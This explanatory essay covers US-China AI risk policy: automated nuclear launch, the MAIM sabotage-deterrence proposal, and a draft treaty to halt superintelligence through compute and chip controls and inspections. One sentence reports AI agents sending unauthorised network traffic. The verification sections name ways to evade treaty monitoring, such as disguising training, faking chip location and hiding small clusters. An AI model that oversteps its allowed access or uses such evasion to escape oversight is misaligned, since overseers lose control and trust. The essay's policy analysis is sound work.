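Each state is safer if it automates, whatever its rival does, but both are worse off if both automate than if neither does. Two racing developers face the same prisoner's dilemma when the level of danger is low. For the two states, the dilemma holds only if the chance of a mistaken launch is between 0.75% and 1.5% per year. Above that range, neither state would gain from automating, and below it, both would be safer with automated systems. A state that overestimates how reliable its software is could therefore automate when it should not, and expose its rival to the resulting mistakes.

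Automation also removes the time people have to notice a mistake. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, and radar stations later found no missiles. Waiting a few minutes was very valuable because it kept options open while more evidence arrived. An automated system would have been safe only if its designers had foreseen that kind of error. Human control doesn't guarantee safety either, since another officer might have passed the warning on.

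### Checking a promise of human control

Inspectors can count missiles, but an automated launcher may look the same from outside as one that waits for a person's order. The difference can be a software setting that an engineer could change in minutes, and a state that let inspectors examine the code would show its rival how to attack it. Even years of watching exercises would not show whether a person would control the launcher in a war, because a state might switch to automatic control only in a crisis. The checks on computer chips that some treaty proposals rely on would not show who gives the order to fire.

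A state could also keep its promise while giving humans little real control. For example, an officer who has to approve 400 targets in an hour has nine seconds for each. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. They have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

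Automating nuclear retaliation deters a first strike only if the rival knows about it, so a state that automates in secret risks a mistaken launch without gaining deterrence. This gives states some reason to keep a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, even without inspections. States automate drones and missile defence to make them react faster, so they gain less from being open about it. The Lima statement may therefore be easier to keep than the broader promise from Shenzhen.

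Some measures would help without exposing any code. The two armed forces could describe the point at which a person makes the decision and how long that person has to make it, or fit launchers with a mechanical lock that someone must open by hand. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina proposes joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Liao thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that governments should develop them before they suffer terrible harm.

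### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He told a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in dialogue for building confidence. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Tsinghua scholar also calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and would start with narrow problems that both sides share.

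The rivalry continued throughout the talks. On the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect that further restricts China's access to advanced chips. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories must stay ahead to defend the country against Chinese models. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, thinks the United States is trying to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted by bdnews24, thinks the summits have suited China, which wants to keep talking and play for time.

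Others want limits on the technology itself. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Trump has said he opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

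The two camps disagree partly about where the danger lies. If the main danger is that one government misreads the other, a well-run channel could prevent much of the harm, and McGuire's modest expectations would be no great cause for alarm. But if the danger is systems that nobody can control, a warning that one has escaped may come too late. Ansari's opponents would object that an American pause would give Chinese developers the lead. Less ambitious steps avoid this objection because neither country would have to give up any of its technology. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could agree on what counts as an incident and which two offices will answer the line.

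## Threatening to disable a rival's project

An incident channel helps when an AI system does something its owner did not intend, so it offers little to a government that fears a rival's system will work as intended. In the rival AI deployment problem, a state has strong evidence, with a probability above 75%, that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state can accept the deployment, seek an agreement before it happens, or threaten the project with force.

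### Accept, agree or threaten

Accepting a rival's project avoids a conflict, but it leaves the rival free to cut corners on safety, misuse the system or lock in its own values. Most countries have little choice, because they can't credibly threaten a great power. Great powers have sometimes accepted large shifts in power. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power. But the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

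An agreement would have to settle two questions before anyone deployed a system. The first is how a state must show that its system is aligned with its makers' aims. Most governments would accept this condition in principle, since few people want a system that nobody controls, but there is no settled way to prove alignment. The second is what the system may do. Medical research would cause few objections, but physics research could lead to new weapons as well as new energy sources. Even preventing global catastrophes could be contentious, because it might involve surveillance inside other countries. Each side would then need some assurance that the other was complying, for instance by monitoring data centres or by holding a key that its rival needs to start a large training run.

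One advantage of a threat is that a state can make it alone. Iran's nuclear programme has faced sanctions, covert sabotage and threats of air strikes. Sanctions helped produce the 2015 nuclear agreement, which the United States left three years later. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but it only delayed the programme. When one measure fails, states may be tempted to try a stronger one, and a nuclear-armed target could retaliate with far more force than Iran could.

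The main argument for an agreement is that the alternatives look worse, because a great power is unlikely to accept a rival's deployment and coercion could start a war. But this comparison assumes that states know how close their rivals are to deploying. American intelligence overestimated Germany's progress towards a nuclear bomb and the Soviet missile force of the late 1950s, and it underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build a bomb. The leading state also has little reason to agree to limits if it expects to win, though a threat to disable its project may give it one.

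### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a system of deterrence on such threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

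1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and might even neutralise their nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals' survival is at stake in both cases.
2. Rivals can see such a bid for dominance coming, because it requires enormous data centres and AI companies guard their secrets poorly.
3. Rivals can disable the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattack or, as a last resort, physical attack.
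4. They would rather do this than wait for the bid to succeed.
5. The state considering the bid knows all this, so it does not make one.

The clearest example of a bid is what the proposal calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. At this stage, a lead of a few months could become decisive.

The argument is partly a prediction about what states will do and partly advice on how to make the result less dangerous. The three proposers advise states to say which projects they would not tolerate, try mild measures before harsher ones, build data centres far from cities, and let each other inspect them. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that they expected MAIM to become "the default regime".

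Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assigns probabilities to the prediction, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that China attacks and the United States backs down, and a 17% chance that China attacks, the United States does not back down, and the conflict continues. The percentages are guesses, but they show that someone can find the argument fairly plausible and still expect it to fail often and dangerously.

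Official statements from 2026 support the first premise more than the conclusion. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* reports that Trump said in September, "Whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese official who took him literally would have good reason to fear an American victory. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote that month that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But Trump was explaining why the United States should not slow down. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* adds that an American executive order of November 2025 compared the country's AI effort to the Manhattan Project. These statements give no sign that fear of sabotage is restraining Washington.

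### When a strike pays

Whether a rival has reason to attack depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the project would bring dominance, s the chance that a strike would work, L the rival's loss if the project succeeded, and C the cost of the retaliation that would follow a strike. The rival gains from striking if

p × s × L > C

Suppose p is 0.3, s is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 10. The strike prevents an expected loss of 15 and causes a loss of 10, so it is worthwhile. If the project has only a 0.15 chance of bringing dominance, the strike prevents an expected loss of 7.5 and is not worthwhile. With the other figures unchanged, the strike breaks even when that chance is 0.2.

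| Project | Chance of dominance | Chance the strike works | Expected loss prevented | Cost of retaliation | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced and concentrated at a few sites | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Less advanced | 0.15 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 10 | No |
| Advanced but spread over many sites | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Advanced, with an owner ready to retaliate harder | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | No |

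The two governments may disagree about all of these numbers. If the developer puts its chance of dominance at 10% and the rival puts it at 30%, the developer will feel safe while the rival prepares to strike. Spreading the computers over many sites protects a project only if the rival knows about it. A rival that still believes it faces the project in the first row would attack the one in the third, accepting a loss of 10 to prevent a loss of 6. And if neither side has said what it would tolerate, the developer can unknowingly do something the rival won't tolerate, and the rival can underestimate how strongly the developer would retaliate.

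Even when both sides judge the numbers correctly, a strike that is worthwhile for the rival does not always deter the developer's bid. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to the developer, and that the bid costs 10 and has a 30% chance of success if no strike stops it. If a strike is certain to come but works only half the time, the bid has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is more than it costs, so the developer goes ahead and the rival attacks. The strike would have to work more than two thirds of the time to deter the bid.

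Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make the related objection that a state would lose about as much by halting its own project as it would in an attack, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and would have a reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This reasonably defends the weaker claim that threats slow a race, but the original argument was that nobody would make the bid.

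### What a rival can see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes a state could make about a rival's progress. It might see the rival stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that the rival is close to superintelligence. Or it might count chips and data centres carefully but miss a new algorithm that makes them far more productive. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers had on comparable systems, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

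Suppose 10 of every 100 large AI projects would bring dominance, and a warning sign appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the 90 harmless ones. The sign then appears in 8 dangerous projects and 18 harmless ones, so a project with the sign has an 8 in 26 chance of being dangerous, or about 31%. That is above the 20% threshold, so a state using the numbers in the first row of the table would strike all 26. It would hit 18 harmless projects and miss two dangerous ones.

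The events of 2026 suggest that outside observers could do even worse. OpenAI took about two months to understand its own agents' unauthorised traffic, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information, though it might look harder.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would improve visibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot see, but it needs the threat to obtain the inspections that would reveal them. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than a dangerous AI project, such as ordinary data centres or other industries,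 but this would look much more like blackmail. Espionage is less drastic, and Hendrycks and Khoja say states would start with it and move to inspections later. Whether this works depends on how much the spies can see before inspections begin.

### Where to draw the line

AI development has no clear event to deter, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event that is hard to mistake for anything else. An AI developer can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney call a salami-slicing problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. MIRI adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that its abilities can grow after training as people find better ways to use it.

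Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Anthropic's figures from August 2026 show how hard that line would be to apply. The company already had far more agents than that doing research and engineering, but people were still involved in every area it measured. The share of research that Claude led had grown greatly in six months, with no obvious point at which a rival should have acted. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

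Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Delaney similarly points out that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and is more careful because of that uncertainty.

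These examples show that a vague line can deter, but both involve acts that the other side would recognise. A government knows when its power grid has failed or an aircraft has entered its airspace, but it may not know when a foreign laboratory has automated the last part of its research. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that mild early measures could communicate a limit that nobody had stated in advance, but this would work only if the target understood which activity had provoked them. Covert sabotage is poorly suited to this because the target might mistake it for an accident.

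Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. MIRI thinks the recursion could be too quick for that, and objects that this line comes at the last possible moment in any case. It would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could see these activities more easily, but the limit would also block many harmless and useful projects.

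### Escalation

An attack on a data centre could lead to a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking. If the United States expected that, it would treat Chinese threats as bluffs. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could disable the other's hundreds of AI-related sites without nuclear weapons.

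Kluth compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver does best by convincing the other that they will not swerve, so both have reason to throw away their steering wheels. If both do, they crash. Similarly, the United States might commit in advance to massive retaliation against any sabotage, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest it could, and China might commit to carrying out sabotage regardless of the consequences.

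The economist Thomas Schelling described a way to make such threats believable. A state can take a limited step that raises the chance of a war neither side wants, and then offer to stop. It doesn't have to convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war deliberately. A series of escalating attacks would work this way, and each stage would give both governments time to negotiate. But the threat would be believable only because the situation could get out of control, which is what the critics fear.

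MIRI reports a milder outcome from tabletop exercises in which people played the American and Chinese governments. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. This situation was stable, but it didn't stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The exercises are weak evidence in either direction because there were few of them, and players who face no real danger may be calmer or more reckless than ministers.

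A strike is also a unilateral act that is hard to reverse, and several states might be able to carry one out. If three states could each attack a harmless project, and each had an independent 16% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, at least one would attack 41% of the time. The most fearful state would in effect decide for all of them, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that this state might not be one of the two leaders in AI. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

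A commenter defending the proposal below Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out that stealing a rival's model weights also reduces its advantage. Theft could therefore preserve the balance of power without the damage of an attack. It would not address the other danger in the first premise, because two governments would then have a system that either might fail to control.

### The difference from nuclear retaliation

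Under mutual assured destruction, a state can wait until it has been attacked to respond, because its submarines and hidden missiles can survive a first strike. It does not need to act on a doubtful warning. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful, which depended on neither side gaining from striking first. In their earlier critique, he and his co-authors warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

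Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are holding the proposal to the wrong standard. They argue that it doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't need forces that survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't need to know who was responsible, since the prospect of losing the project can deter a developer regardless of who might destroy it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, and hope it would hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

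The reply explains how MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, but it also concedes that MAIM lacks the feature that makes nuclear deterrence reassuring. A state with a secure nuclear force can wait safely, while a state relying on sabotage loses its power to act if it waits too long. Iran is also a worrying comparison, because outside powers mostly just delayed its nuclear program, even though it had no nuclear weapons.

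### The reward for hiding

If rivals attack the projects they can see, developers have a reason to hide theirs. A government could disperse its computers, move them underground, or spread false reports that its research was going badly. This would make a strike less likely to succeed, but it could also make one come sooner.

Suppose the rival in the original example could wait a year and learn for certain whether the project would bring dominance. Striking now is worth 15 − 10 = 5. After a year, the rival would strike only if the project would bring dominance, which has a 30% chance of being true. The strike would then be worth 50 − 10 = 40, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12. But if the developer is moving to hidden sites, and a strike in a year would have only a 20% chance of working, waiting is worth 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3. The rival then does better to strike now, before it knows whether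 the project would bring dominance. Striking now is also better if a later strike would be just as effective but a dangerous project would have more than a 58% chance of being finished within the year.

For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also think such protection would be slow and expensive, because large data centres are hard to put underground. But security measures that keep out Chinese intelligence also keep out criminals who might steal a model and use it for attacks. A rule that discourages strong security would protect the balance between governments but would make theft easier for everyone else.

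Mazarr recommends almost the opposite. He wants the United States to conceal, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, prepare society to withstand AI-enabled attacks, keep up with China in AI, and watch Chinese progress closely. He also wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, and likewise favours a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

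The disagreement is largely about how suddenly a lead could become decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and with delays before discoveries become factories or weapons. If he is right, no single advance would justify a war, and protecting a data centre well simply makes an attack less tempting. He also reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading companies are planning to automate their research, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that those plans will fail. If a short period of automated research could produce dominance, a well-protected data centre might be hiding an attempt to achieve it.

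### The threat as backing for an agreement

On its own, the threat of sabotage gives states reasons to strike early and to hide their work, and each behaviour encourages the other. An agreement with inspections could weaken both incentives. In the earlier example, a warning sign that appeared in 20% of harmless projects led a state to attack 18 of them. If inspectors could explain most of these signs, so that only 2% of harmless projects still looked suspicious, the state would attack only about two. A state that expected inspections to continue could also wait more safely for better evidence.

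Delaney concludes that even if states begin to restrain each other through such threats, the restraint will last only if they can verify it, because otherwise each has a reason to abandon it first. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as scaffolding for agreements that states can enforce, and doubt that governments would accept inspections without some pressure. Both the critics and the proposers think that threats without verification would be dangerous, so they are closer here than their argument over nuclear analogies suggests.

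They disagree about what should come first. Mazarr's promise not to attack could make talks easier, but he admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to be enough. If both governments kept the promise in every case, they would give up one means of enforcing an agreement. A narrower promise would avoid this by ruling out attacks only on declared and inspected projects, leaving open what would happen to secret ones. Developers would then have a reason to declare their projects, because doing so would make them safer from attack.

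An agreement could also include countries that cannot sabotage anyone. Under deterrence alone, a state has a say over a rival's project only if it can disable that project, so the few governments able to do so would decide for all the others.

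## A treaty to halt superintelligence

An agreement with inspections needs rules on what to inspect, who inspects and what happens to a state that cheats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes such rules in fifteen articles. The four researchers, who work at MIRI, think developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend) before one of them builds superintelligence. In their view, even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt until researchers solve alignment, which could take decades.

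People could keep using existing AI models during the halt, but nobody could train much more capable ones. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that before training a model, so the rules restrict the computing power, chips and new methods developers would need to build one. Anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that negotiators would revise.

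### Two governments in charge

Any state could join the agreement, but an Executive Council would run it. The Council's initial members would be the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips and monitor training, and either government could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency the head could change a limit alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council could adopt amendments.

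Scher and colleagues defend this structure by arguing that the two countries lead in AI and that a small Council can act quickly. They think other powerful states might join the Council. Until then, most of the world would be subject to a halt run by two foreign governments instead of a race between foreign companies.

### Limits on training

The draft limits the total computing power that goes into training a model.

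| Kind of training | FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban's limit is well below the size of training runs that developers already do. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and the largest Chinese training runs have since reached about 20 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of training. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

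The separate limit on further training deals with models that people can already download. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could try to stop anyone from greatly improving them. The limit would not prevent small changes, such as removing a model's refusals, which take far less training.

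Before a monitored run, a developer would have to report its code and data and estimate how many FLOP the run would need. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

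Requiring two approvals makes wrongful approval less likely but wrongful blocking more likely. In the earlier voting example, where each judge errs 16% of the time, two judges would both approve a harmful run 3% of the time, but a good one only 71% of the time. Real inspectors might do worse, because each government would have a commercial reason to refuse the other's companies.

### Rules for chips

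The draft treaty would require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Few individuals own that much capacity. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters above the limit could move their chips to a monitored site and keep using them remotely.

Members would have 120 days to register and consolidate their clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the Technical Body certified their destruction, since someone might otherwise repair them in secret. The timetable is optimistic. Under an appendix, authorities would be expected to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100,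 but they would have two years to find the smallest, far longer than the 120 days in the treaty text.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Taiwan could not join the treaty in the ordinary way because its status is disputed, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

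Members could normally sell chips to each other. Selling chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent, because a country could join the treaty, build factories, then leave and keep making chips for years.

### How long a breakout would take

Breakout time is how long a state would need to succeed after it starts breaking the agreement, and therefore how long others have to notice and respond. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum in the number format the draft uses. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could keep without monitoring, would need about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 11.7 days and two years, because they assume less precise arithmetic, which lets each chip do about two and a half times as many operations per second.

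Reaching the limit violates the treaty, but it is far from superintelligence. The same 1,000 chips would need 19 months to match the largest Chinese training runs and almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. These delays protect other states by giving intelligence agencies longer to discover the cluster. If the agencies had a 10% chance of discovering it each month, they would have an 86% chance of finding it within 19 months, compared with 10% within one month.

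Better algorithms shorten all these times. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows how long it would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 5 years |
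| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10 days | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3 days | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 1 day | 2 months |

If training efficiency tripled each year, then after three years a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would produce a model as capable as one that needs 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, more than the largest Chinese training runs have used. To preserve the original level of safety, the Technical Body would have to keep lowering the limits and the number of chips that people could own without monitoring. Eventually it would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress may also be faster than they assume. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, as Ho of Epoch AI estimates, sixteen chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in six months after the first year and in 18 days after the second.

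A sudden advance would be more dangerous than the steady trend, because governments would have no time to adjust. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. Another improvement of that size would shorten the 19-month project to under three months.

### Restricting research

The draft therefore restricts research as well as computing power. It covers four kinds of work:

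- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model across scattered sites or evade the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would classify each activity as prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The draft permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities. That boundary would cause many disputes, because a cheaper way to train a model on medical images may also work for a chatbot.

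Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them essential. Inspectors could interview these staff, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Governments could also offer them other work. In the 1990s, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their knowledge.

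The ban has a precedent in American law, but its legality is uncertain. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private company. The government relied on this rule when it sued *The Progressive* in 1979 over the hydrogen bomb article, but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

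The plan's reason for leaving existing models running is weaker now. In August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, but a year later Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. Interviews with a few thousand people would reveal less if agents did most of the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could automate AI development, a treaty would have to control how people use them as well as how they train them. This would be far more intrusive, since inspectors would need to know what a model was working on as well as whether a data centre was training one.

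### What inspectors could detect

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. It recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, and a state could split a large training run among several small sites. The last column of the table gives the paper's November 2024 estimates of how soon each method, except interviews and whistleblowers, could be ready.

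| Method | What it can detect | How it fails | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and sales | Chips that disappear after leaving the factory | Misses chips sold or smuggled before tracking began | Within a year |
| Site inspections and cameras | Chips that someone removes, adds or alters at a declared site | Misses undeclared sites | At once, if states grant access |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites, roughly 10,000 chips or more | Misses small sites and cannot show what a data centre computes | Within a year for satellite images |
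| Slow connections between groups of chips | Prevents large training runs instead of detecting them | New methods may train models over slow connections | Within a year |
| Location signals from chips | Chips that have moved | A state may extract a chip's secret key and fake its location | 2 to 4 years |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Forbidden computations | A manufacturer may build in a hidden weakness | 2 to 5 years |
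| Repeating part of the declared work | False records of what chips did | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | 1 to 5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites, false records and forbidden research | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Existing practice, but witnesses need protection |

Limiting connection speeds is the most useful technical method that works with existing equipment. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, while a chatbot answering questions sends little more than text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of about 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The group could still answer users' questions but could contribute little to a large training run. It would also struggle to provide images and video, which need faster connections.

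Measuring power consumption at a data centre is less reliable, because a state could disguise training as ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% slower. Inspectors could make it more reliable by examining the code once and recording how much power the approved work uses. They would need to examine the code again only if that pattern of power use changed.

A chip would report its location by answering signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far it was from each server. It would prove its identity with a secret key. A more ambitious device would put the chip and a small supervising processor in a case that destroys the chip if opened. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version within two years and fit it to existing chips, but it would work only if both governments trusted the manufacturer. A year later, Scher and colleagues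 knew of no significant progress on such devices and still expected secure versions to take two to five years. An agreement that began before the devices were ready would depend on inspectors with continuous access to the buildings that house the chips.

Such access has precedents. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of designated former missile factories for thirteen years. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. But inspecting a data centre could expose trade secrets and military information in a way that a camera at a factory gate would not.

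### Secret projects

A state would find it hard to hide 100,000 AI chips. Each H100 uses 700 watts, so a site of that size needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, along with power lines and cooling that satellites can see. The state might disguise the site as an aluminium smelter, which also uses a lot of electricity, but inspectors could visit smelters. A cluster of 1,000 chips would be easier to hide, because it uses less than one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

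The chips for such a cluster may already be beyond anyone's control. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred secret clusters of 1,000 chips. Sales records and surveillance of the black market might locate many of the chips, but a few missing clusters would keep each government suspicious of the other.

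Whistleblowers could help most with these small sites. Even a secret project needs engineers and builders, and some of them may fear superintelligence. The draft voids any contract that would silence whistleblowers and requires members to offer them and their families asylum, though asylum helps less if they cannot leave the country.

Members could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the whole Council must consent to the inspection, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless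 three quarters of the executive council vote against it. The United States and China would still have their own spies, and the Technical Body would have to give both governments everything it learned.

### Leaving, or never joining

The agreement has no end date, but a member can leave with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. This would prevent a small country from joining to obtain chips and then leaving with them, but a great power that had decided to race to build superintelligence would keep its chips. With 100,000 chips at a single site, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days, the same time a small secret cluster needs for a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

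This is the commitment problem again. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that the draft treaty leaves out. Each government could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, new chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working, or members could put their data centres in third countries, which could seize them. These measures would make withdrawal less attractive, but a switch would also let a hostile government or a hacker shut down a country's AI services.

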